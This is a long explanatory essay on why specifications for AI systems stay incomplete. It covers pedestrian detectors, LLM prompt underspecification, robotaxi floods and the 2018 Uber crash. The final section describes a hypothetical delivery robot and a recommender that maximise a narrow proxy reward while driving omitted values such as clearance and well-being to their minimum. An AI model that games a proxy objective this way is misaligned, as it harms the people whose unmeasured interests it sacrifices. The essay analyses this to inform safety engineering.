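Suppose people agree unanimously on 950 of 1,000 pictures and split 60 to 40 on the other 50. A detector can then agree with a person's judgement at most 98% of the time on average (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6), so no detector could meet a requirement of 99.9% agreement with human judgement.

Developers usually handle such disagreement by taking a majority vote and treating the result as correct. If each of three labellers has a 60% chance of saying yes, the majority says yes with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Two teams labelling the same 50 pictures independently would therefore reach different majority answers on about 23. A detector that matched the first team's labels perfectly would score 97.7% against the second's. In a test report, the 2.3% shortfall would look like a performance problem, even though the detector had reproduced all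 of its own developers' labels.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, report a related measurement for text. They used a language model to judge whether answers met written requirements, such as giving a summary at the beginning, and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. Human and model agreed 95.6% of the time on average, so about one verdict in 23 differed even though the requirement was written out. Some of those differences will be the model's mistakes, but the researchers also point out that when a judge's verdicts are unstable, especially compared with people's, the requirement itself is likely to be ambiguous.

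Some disagreement arises because labellers get tired or because a still picture may not show enough, rather than from the concept itself. Polanyi recalls that the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and recognised him only in a film of him walking about. Showing labellers a few seconds of video would presumably settle some disputes about pedestrians too. A written ruling would settle others, such as whether to count people wheeling bicycles. Any disagreement that remains after better evidence and a clear ruling comes from people wanting different things.

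### When people want different things

In Kuwajima and colleagues' example, the fine-day figures allow the model to miss one pedestrian in ten but one vehicle in five. According to a note to the table, there are many pedestrians in fine daytime and they have priority, whereas vehicles have priority on rainy nights. The figures are precise, but they imply a ranking of pedestrians' safety against that of people in cars, and not everybody would rank them that way.

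The same choice arises in the braking system whenever the detector is unsure. Braking early protects whoever may be in the road but puts the people in the car behind at risk. Someone who thinks missing a real pedestrian is 10 times worse than braking for nothing wants the car to brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above about 9%, as in the loss-function example. Someone who thinks it is 50 times worse wants the car to brake above about 2%. If the detector puts the probability at 5%, only the second person wants the car to brake, even though the two can agree about every fact of the scene.

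They could improve their estimates by adding the speed of the car behind, the state of the road and the likely injuries, but these details would not determine how much risk to one person is worth accepting to spare another.

A developer can formally complete the specification by writing k = 10 into the requirements, but validation will still be a problem because no value of k will match the intentions of stakeholders who disagree. Leaving the number out doesn't avoid the choice, since the loss function still needs a ratio.

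Some disputes of this kind are settled in practice. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that in some accidents the driver would have been better off if the airbag had stayed closed, and that the usual safety goal ignores these cases. People accept this goal because opening the airbag is better on average than doing nothing. That agreement came from experience with many accidents, and the risks fall mostly on the person who benefits. Agreement is likely to be harder to reach when one person benefits and another bears the risk.

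### When every request sets a new task

Developers of a pedestrian detector can study its one task for years, but a general-purpose language model gets a new task with each request. The companies that build these models write general documents about how the models should behave, but they write them before the request exists. The request also seldom describes the task completely. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that earlier work in linguistics identified underspecification as a common feature of human language.

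This may matter little to a single user, who can ask again. It matters more when a developer builds a product on a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with every customer's question. Yang and colleagues, who studied this case, call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a travel adviser whose prompt covers tone, budget and tastes but never mentions visas, so a customer could follow its advice and be refused entry at the border.

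The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they gathered candidate requirements from published prompts, from a language model asked to imagine failures, and from errors that smaller models made. Three people then picked the requirements they thought important, and the researchers kept every requirement that at least one of them picked, which left 20 for each task. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20, and measured how often three models' answers met the stated and the unstated requirements.

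Leaving out a requirement reduced the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, probably because developers had already trained their models to meet them. It was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather or the visa reminder, which only international travellers need.

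Training has already determined any behaviour that a model shows reliably without instruction, so that behaviour isn't part of the specification gap. But the developer doesn't control that training. When Yang and colleagues replaced models with newer versions of the same family, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the share for stated requirements. After one minor update, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce answers that readers could skim. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no test to catch the change.

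Stating every requirement in the prompt only partly solved the problem, because models followed each one less reliably when given many at once. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only that one. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many of those met less often had no obvious conflict. These models date from 2024, and later ones may well handle long lists better. The study was also small, with 60 requirements and prompts that the researchers had constructed, and it did not observe developers at work.

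Even so, this gap differs from the one in "pedestrian". Anybody could have written "Remind travellers of visa requirements", but the writer didn't think of it, and there are a great many such instructions to think of. Task complexity, in the sense of a concept that is hard to define, explains little here. A task can also be difficult and still have a precisely defined goal, as in Go, where the rules specify exactly who has won.

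Yang and colleagues used a search program to choose which requirements to state in the prompt and which to leave to the model's default behavior. This raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Because the best selection depends on the model, they recommend that developers keep the full list of requirements outside the prompt and, whenever the prompt or the model changes, check that the model meets every requirement, including those the prompt leaves out.

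## Operating environments that cannot be listed in advance

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a pedestrian, the braking system's engineers would still have to write W, the assumptions about the world. Assumptions such as how quickly the brakes slow the car hold on some roads and fail on others, so the engineers need to know what conditions the car could encounter. They cannot find out all of these conditions before the car is in use, which causes part of the specification gap.

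### Two billion combinations and one short rule

An obvious first step is to list the factors that vary, such as light, rain, road surface and traffic. Suppose the engineers choose 12 factors and give each of them 6 values. The number of possible situations is then 6¹² = 2,176,782,336, or about 2.2 billion. A team that tested one situation every second would need 69 years, and a thirteenth factor would raise that to more than 400. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, give the general formula, in which Ω is the set of all situations and each Ωᵢ is the set of values of one factor:

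|Ω| = |Ω₁| × |Ω₂| × … × |Ω_d|

The number of situations alone is less of an obstacle than it seems, because one rule can cover many of them, as the earlier rule about snow does. The rule "never drive faster than the speed from which the car can stop within the distance it can see" covers all 2.2 billion situations, because the 12 factors affect the safe speed only through visibility and braking. Pal and colleagues distinguish the full number of situations from a smaller effective number, which counts only those that call for different treatment. Knowledge of physics can make the effective number much smaller.

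A short rule is harder to trust when the car meets a condition that nobody listed. Suppose the 12 factors include six intensities of rain but not the depth of water on the road. During a storm, the dip under a railway bridge fills with water. The stopping rule still allows the car to drive on because visibility is good. Nothing marks the case as missing, since the storm has a value for each of the 12 factors. An engineer who thinks of standing water can add it to the list in an afternoon, but nobody knows how many other factors are missing.

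Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour under all conditions. They expect such environments to contain conditions that were unknown or even unknowable beforehand, and conclude that the resulting specification will inevitably be insufficient. They treat this difficulty as independent of the learning technique, so a hand-programmed detector would face it too.

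A rule to stop whenever the situation is unfamiliar would cover the unlisted cases only if the car could recognise those situations and stop safely in them. A flooded road can look much like a wet one, so the car may fail to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that act in the physical world, points out that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. Stopping in the middle of a junction may keep a car's passenger safe but can hold up an ambulance.

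### A wall that might move

Some assumptions are so obvious that nobody would think of writing them down. Abeywickrama and colleagues give an example from two software researchers, Maoz and Ringert, in which engineers use synthesis to build a controller for a warehouse robot. In synthesis, a program tries to construct a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy a specification. The engineers' specification requires that the robot never hit a wall. The program finds that no controller can guarantee this, because the specification contains no assumptions about the environment and so allows the walls to move and hit the robot. Adding the assumption that walls cannot move removes this problem.

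The engineers had written the requirements (R) but stated no assumptions about the environment (W). Under the relation W, S ⊢ R, no specification (S) could guarantee the requirements without those assumptions. A human worker given the same instruction would have used common sense to fill them in.

The program's refusal was useful because it made the engineers look for what was missing. Training has no equivalent check. If developers train a robot in a warehouse whose walls never move, its controller may well depend on the walls staying fixed, even though nobody has written that assumption down. A manager who later installs partitions on wheels will have no record of the assumption to check.

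Synthesis also reveals only when the assumptions are too weak to support the requirement. It does not detect false assumptions, so "walls cannot move" passes even in a building full of sliding doors. The engineers could instead weaken R and require only that the robot never drive into a wall. A robot can always satisfy that by standing still, so they would also have to require that it do its work.

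Filling in the missing knowledge can also make a specification much longer. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention an infusion pump for which verification gave a false result because the specification was incomplete. To eliminate the false result, the engineers had to replace the specification with one they described as "much more complex".

### How far a car must drive to show that failures are rare

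Engineers who can't list every situation can let the car drive and count its failures. Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without any failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the engineers need enough failure-free miles that a car with rate r would have had at most a 1 − C chance of completing them. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

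n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads, which stood at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.00, so

n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock call the figure a lower bound, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the formula gives about 3.9 million failure-free miles.

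That report describes a Google fleet of 55 cars, and fleets are much larger now. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (544 fewer) and 92% fewer that caused a serious injury (35 fewer). The second comparison rests on about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 38. If Waymo's own figures are right, a car can meet situations that nobody listed and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

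A low average doesn't show that the car can handle any particular situation. Suppose a situation arises once in 10 million miles, and the engineers want 95% confidence that the car mishandles it less than one time in ten. By the same formula, they need about 30 encounters without a failure, which would take about 300 million miles of driving. In practice they would stage the encounters on a test track, but they can only stage situations that somebody has already thought of.

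### Estimating how often something new turns up

Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet a new kind of event without knowing what the event will be. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on the German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a log contains N events, drawn independently from the same distribution, and N₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log is

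N₁ / N

To see why, we can remove one event from the log at random and look for others of its kind among the rest. There will be none if that kind occurred only once, which is true for a fraction N₁/N of the events. All the events come from the same distribution, so the chance that the next event is of a kind missing from the whole log is also about N₁/N.

A car's log might contain 50,000 events, with 150 kinds seen only once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is then 150/50,000, or 0.3%. If the car logs 20 events an hour, it will meet a new kind about once every 17 hours. A fleet of 2,500 cars would log another 50,000 events in a single hour, and about 150 of them would be of kinds absent from the original log. Most would be harmless, such as a man carrying a canoe. The estimate gives only the total probability of these new kinds and doesn't identify the dangerous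 ones.

The result also depends on how people divide events into kinds. Pal and colleagues show this with recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, so each state had fewer recordings on average. They extend Good and Turing's idea from states that never appear in the data to states that appear fewer than a chosen number of times, and call the total probability of these states the blind-spot mass. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five recordings. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

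Both data sets are very small for so many categories, and the researchers calculated the probabilities from the observed frequencies. The 95% therefore probably reflects how finely they divided the categories at least as much as anything about the world. Someone keeping a driving log also chooses how finely to divide events. If "object on the road" is a single category, a mattress and a fallen power line count as the same kind of event, and the estimate comes out low. A more sensible rule would be to group two events only if the car should respond to them in the same way, but that requires someone to know the right response to each.

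Pal and colleagues also write out how poorly covered states can hide in an average. If B is their total probability, then

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered states + B × accuracy in poorly covered states

A hypothetical system that is right 99% of the time in well-covered states, which make up 95% of cases, and 60% of the time in the remaining 5% is right about 97% of the time overall. It is wrong in 40% of cases in the poorly covered states, but a buyer who sees only the overall figure might expect errors to be occasional everywhere.

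Estimates of this kind also have a mathematical limit. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no estimator of the unseen probability is consistent for every distribution, which means roughly that more data need not reduce the estimate's error relative to the true value. Engineers therefore have to make a further assumption about how the rare kinds are distributed in the world.

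The mileage formula and the Good–Turing estimate both rely on the environment staying the same. They also treat events as independent, but a single storm can flood twenty streets in one afternoon.

### Roads that change after the test

Engineers call it data drift when a system starts to receive different inputs, or the same inputs in different proportions, while the right answer to each input stays the same. In the earlier notation, p(x) changes and f does not. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 2% in snow. In a city where 1% of pedestrians appear in snow, it misses 0.12% of pedestrians. In a city where 20% do, the same detector misses 0.48%, four times as many. Companies face this problem when they expand. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's preparations for snowier winters as it entered more cities.

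Concept drift is a change in f, the mapping from inputs to right answers. Suppose a town starts giving priority to people waiting at the kerb. When the camera shows someone waiting, the car used to be right to take no action, but now it should slow down. Engineers can often detect data drift by comparing new camera pictures with old ones, but this doesn't reveal concept drift, because the pictures look the same and only the labels are out of date.

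Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a mobility device for children with disabilities. As a child's skills develop, the device should change how much it helps and how often, so behaviour that was right last year may be wrong now. They note that this kind of change, called drift, can be sudden, gradual or recurring. On the road, for example, a new traffic law takes effect on a particular day, electric scooters spread over several years, and snow returns every winter. Retraining a driving model on the latest pictures helps it handle the scooters, but if developers used only summer pictures, it might do worse when the snow returned.

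Even in a year without drift, engineers would not know p(x) exactly. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, builds this into a definition of acceptable safety. Let A be the assumptions about the operating domain and G the guarantees that the system's output must meet. The system is acceptably safe if

(total p(x) of inputs where A and G both hold) / (total p(x) of inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

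where AC is the lowest acceptable probability. Burton then observes that nobody can ever characterise p perfectly for something as complex as automated driving. Testers have to replace it with counts from the inputs they have recorded, so any failure rate they measure is only an approximation of the rate in use.

Sometimes an approximation is good enough. The detector in the snow example misses between 0.1% and 2% of pedestrians whatever the weather, so if 2% were acceptable, the engineers wouldn't need to know how often it snows. This reasoning works only for conditions they have named and tested, because they have neither a failure rate nor a frequency for a condition that nobody has named. Burton's fraction also leaves out every input that violates A, so a car could fail on all of those inputs and still meet the criterion.

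In *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context and should adapt as that context changes. They add that open environments may include adversaries. Someone who wants a car to fail will look for inputs it handles badly and present them on purpose, so inputs that were extremely rare in the test data can become common.

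### Other road users respond

Pedestrians, unlike snow, adjust to how the car behaves. The braking calculation assumed that pedestrians enter the car's path at least 20 metres ahead, and the car needed 16.6 metres to stop. If people learn that these cars always brake, some may start to step out at 15 metres, and the car would still be moving at about 17 km/h when it reached them. The controller would meet its specification every time, but its reliable braking would have helped make the 20-metre assumption false.

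The probability of meeting an input depends on the system h, so p(x) in the error formula becomes p_h(x). Engineers who test a cautious version of a self-driving car measure its errors among people who are used to a cautious car. If they then release a more assertive version, their measurements will come from the wrong population.

Abeywickrama and colleagues quote another Highway Code rule, that a driver should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car has obeyed it depends on what the other driver does next, so engineers cannot specify the manoeuvre without making an assumption about that driver. They also describe an automated car in a busy market square, where people wander across the road. The safest course is to wait until the way ahead is clear, but a car that creeps forward is more likely to get through. Creeping works because people make room for the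 car, and how readily they do so probably varies from town to town.

Other machines react too. Rueß and Burton expect automated vehicles from different manufacturers to follow different norms of behaviour and to form temporary systems on the road that no single manufacturer has much control over. Even cars from one company can get in each other's way, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, the traffic lights went out, and Waymo cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

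The engineers had planned for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a human that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

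Suppose ten people answer requests from cars, and each request takes a minute. If one traffic signal fails at a time, a few requests arrive each hour and every car gets an answer at once. If many signals fail together and 350 requests arrive within ten minutes, the staff can answer only 100 of them in that time. The other 250 cars block the road while they wait, the last of them for another 25 minutes.

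The rule was therefore sound for a single car at a single dark signal, but it seems to have depended on an assumption about how many cars would need help at once. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. It suggests that this is difficult for a company that treats each vehicle as independent rather than as part of a broader system. Cyprus Mail puts Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, and the problem might never have appeared with a fleet of a few dozen. After the outage, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

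### Flooded streets in 2026

Laboratory tests exclude many of these changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that robot tests commonly restrict the objects, workspace, task length and contact with people, so good results don't establish that a robot is suitable for wider use. Robotaxis offer better evidence about open environments, because they drive among the public every day and journalists report on their failures.

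Floods repeatedly caused trouble for Waymo in 2026. In April, floodwater in San Antonio swept away an empty car. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The company told the American road safety regulator that on faster roads, a car might slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo added precautions against flooding with the recall.

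On 20 May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a journalist at the newspaper describes riding in a robotaxi that got stuck in water three times. The third time, under a bridge, other cars were getting through in the left lane, but the robotaxi took the right lane, where there was more water. Waymo said that the flooding had begun before the weather service sent a flash flood advisory. Waymo uses such alerts among other inputs, and this one came too late to keep the cars off the roads. The company suspended service in six cities that month.

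In November 2026 heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and Waymo also paused its service there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars blocked junctions, apparently because they could not or would not drive through the water. In the spring the main complaint had been that cars drove into floods. The software update may have made them more likely to stop, although nobody has established this, and stopped cars block traffic in a crowded city.

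Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes the real world as unpredictable, citing the floods, the power cut, and an incident in April in which at least a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic. The floods are only moderate evidence for this, because "flooded road" is easy to list in advance and Waymo was monitoring the weather before the storm in Atlanta. It was harder to anticipate the forms a flood can take, such as water that arrives before the warning, or a passable lane beside an impassable one. After the Atlanta storm, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a street flooded by a burst water main, which no weather alert would announce, and the company did not answer.

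## How an omission leads to harm

A robotaxi whose engineers never thought of burst water mains can drive for years without an accident, as long as no main bursts in front of it. An omission does harm only if several other things go wrong too. Burton sets these out as a causal chain for learned systems, adapting an older model of how faults in computers lead to failures:

1. The trained model has an insufficiency, a weakness that comes from limits in its training data or its design.
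2. An input arrives that exposes the weakness. Burton calls this a triggering condition.
3. The model produces a wrong output.
4. Later checks fail to catch the wrong output or compensate for it.
5. The system acts unsafely.

Until the second step the insufficiency lies dormant, and possibly nobody knows that it is there.

Burton works this out for weaknesses in the trained model and leaves gaps in the safety requirements to a separate argument, but the two are connected. In his example analysis of a pedestrian detector, he lists underspecification among the causes of poor generalisation, which makes the detector misclassify people or miss them. An omission in the written requirements can have the same effect. If nobody writes a requirement about people lying in the road, probably nobody will collect pictures of them either, and the detector will be bad at recognising them.

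The chain also gives a rough formula for how often an omission leads to an unsafe action, where the vertical bar means "given":

unsafe actions per hour = triggers per hour × P(error | trigger) × P(checks fail | error)

Suppose a car comes across somebody lying in the road once in 100,000 hours of driving, its detector misses half of such people, and later checks catch 80% of the misses. The rate is then

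10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁶

or one unsafe action in a million hours. A single car driving 20 hours a day would need 137 years to cover a million hours, but a fleet of 2,500 would do it in 20 days. This is one reason why a company can test a few dozen cars, find nothing wrong, and run into trouble soon after it expands.

If any of the three factors is zero, the omission is harmless. For example, the requirements for the braking controller might not cover what to do when the detector signals a pedestrian while the car is parked, but a parked car won't hit anybody whatever the controller does. In their October 2026 preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki write that incompleteness alone does not show that a specification is unsafe. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. They see a possible defect where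 at least one of the behaviours that score best under the specification is unacceptable to people, though a safeguard may still stop the system from carrying it out.

### Why checks catch some errors and not others

Burton gives examples of checks that can break the chain at the fourth step. The system can suppress the model's output when the input looks unlike the training data, repeat the calculation by another method, or test whether the output is plausible. For example, a plausibility test can flag an output in which a pedestrian disappears from one picture and reappears in the next, because the pedestrian was probably there throughout.

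Checks like this work well against errors that occur independently from one picture to the next. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one picture out of ten, at random, and the controller fails to brake only if the detector misses the person in three pictures in a row. The chance of that is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if the detector misses someone lying down because its training data contained nobody in that position, the second and third pictures will look much like the first, and three misses in a row will be almost as likely as one. Errors caused by an omission tend to repeat in this way. Burton notes that consecutive errors may be harder to detect than scattered ones, and that a missed pedestrian may be harder to detect than a false alarm.

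His example analysis also shows how limited the protection can be. He lists a comparison with data from other sensors for people the detector misses because of underspecification, but for people it misclassifies for the same reason, he lists no check during operation, only a better balanced training set. Misclassification played a large part in the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car.

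### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a second-by-second record of what the system detected.

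The system first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new.

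The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, from a distance of about 107 metres.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
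| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

For about four seconds, the system tracked an object on the road but never predicted that it would enter the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object, but at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible.

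Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently, so its engineers had programmed the system to withhold braking for one second in an emergency. The operator got no warning during that second. If the system's maximum braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

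The one-second delay probably mattered less than the wrong predictions. The system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how fast the braking could build up, so the car needed about 40 metres to stop from 43 mph. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the woman was only about 22 metres away, and braking at once would have made the impact somewhat slower. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was 74 metres away and the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction would have left plenty of room.

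### What was missing, and what else went wrong

The NTSB's analysis of the crash separates two problems. The system could recognise pedestrians in general but failed to recognise this one, which the investigators treat as a known difficulty of such systems. It also had no means of assigning a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. People sometimes describe the crash as a case of software that didn't know pedestrians could jaywalk, but that describes only the second problem. One earlier sentence in the NTSB's account attributes even the wrong classification to the absence of a crosswalk, but the later analysis is more careful.

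The distinction affects how much of the harm can be attributed to the omission. If the system had steadily classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her movement, even without the missing goal. Even if the goal had existed, it would not have applied to her while the system classified her as a vehicle. The rule about discarding earlier positions made both problems worse, because the system lost what it had learned about her movement each time it reclassified her.

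The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the entire trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. As contributing factors, they listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its failure to deal with complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. They also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

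Uber had removed other barriers as well. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

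So the fourth step of Burton's chain failed several times. If Volvo's braking had been left on, or if an operator had been watching the road, the same omission might well have led only to a hard stop and a log entry.

Uber left jaywalkers out of its software, although they were clearly foreseeable. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The city had put up signs beside the road telling people not to cross there. Uber had even trained its operators for such crossings on a closed course, using motorised dummies. The NTSB concluded that a developer testing in a city should anticipate jaywalkers.

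One line, "pedestrians may cross anywhere", could have closed this part of the specification gap, largely avoiding the difficulty of defining a pedestrian or listing every situation in the world. After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, ended the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation cannot show how much the missing goal contributed, because Uber made all of these changes together and the newer software also classified her correctly.

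### A recall over standing water

Waymo's 2026 recall of cars that might drive into standing water involved a different sort of omission. Waymo had foreseen floods, since it used weather alerts. In Burton's formula, an alert that keeps cars off the streets lowers the number of triggers per hour, but it doesn't help a car that encounters water anyway.

The Atlanta storm was such a case, and it came after the recall, so the precautions Waymo had added had not removed the problem. Anyone who has lived with flash floods could also have foreseen that one can arrive before a warning. Meeting the resulting requirement is harder. "Do not drive into deep water" is as short as the missing rule about pedestrians, but a company that writes it still has most of the work to do, because the car has to judge the depth and a camera shows only the surface.

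### Rewarding speed and forgetting clearance

In Tempe and Atlanta, outside events (a jaywalker and a storm) created situations that nobody had provided for. In some systems, the search for a better score can do this without any outside event. A training or planning program tries many possible behaviours and keeps those that score well, and this can lead it into a situation that nobody provided for.

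Suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor with people, who care about its speed and about its clearance, meaning the room it leaves them. Its value to them is

value = √speed + √clearance

The square roots mean that each extra unit of speed or clearance is worth less than the one before. Speed and clearance draw on the same 10 units of a resource, so their sum cannot exceed 10. The designers reward only speed, which is easy to measure. The robot starts at a speed of 4 and a clearance of 4, with 2 units unused.

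| Speed (the reward) | Clearance | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the incomplete objective works well. The robot uses the spare units to go faster without reducing clearance, and the value comes very close to the maximum of 4.47 at (5, 5). After that, each gain in speed reduces clearance. At a speed of 9 the value is back where it began, and at 10 the robot leaves people no room. The reward rises at every step, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady progress.

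Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The designers give the robot a fixed proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to increase that objective until it gets as close to the maximum as it can.

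Their first theorem is that if this process settles in some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. To prove it, suppose the process had settled with some clearance left. The robot could then raise its reward by giving up a little clearance to go a little faster, so the process hadn't settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. If the value in the example were speed plus clearance, it would rise from 8 to 10 and stay at 10 all the way to (10, 0), because people would value each unit of speed gained as much as the unit of clearance lost.

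The second theorem says when the outcome has to be bad. It depends on two conditions:

- For every level of value u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u is compact, which for such sets means closed and bounded. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for the damage to outweigh whatever the robot gains elsewhere.

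Under these conditions, enough optimisation of any incomplete objective reduces the value for people to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds regardless of which attributes the objective rewards or which optimisation method the robot uses. Conversely, if the first condition fails, someone can construct an incomplete objective that the robot can pursue to the limit while the value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

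The delivery robot illustrates only the first theorem. Its clearance cannot go below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16, which is worse than the starting point but not arbitrarily bad. For a safety engineer, it therefore matters in practice how low an omitted attribute can go, and the limit is different for a robot in a corridor than for one that handles explosives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends videos or posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and the researchers found the same eventual loss whichever two attributes the designers rewarded. Because the value function is invented, the calculation illustrates the theorem but is not evidence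 about any real service.

### How far the theorem reaches

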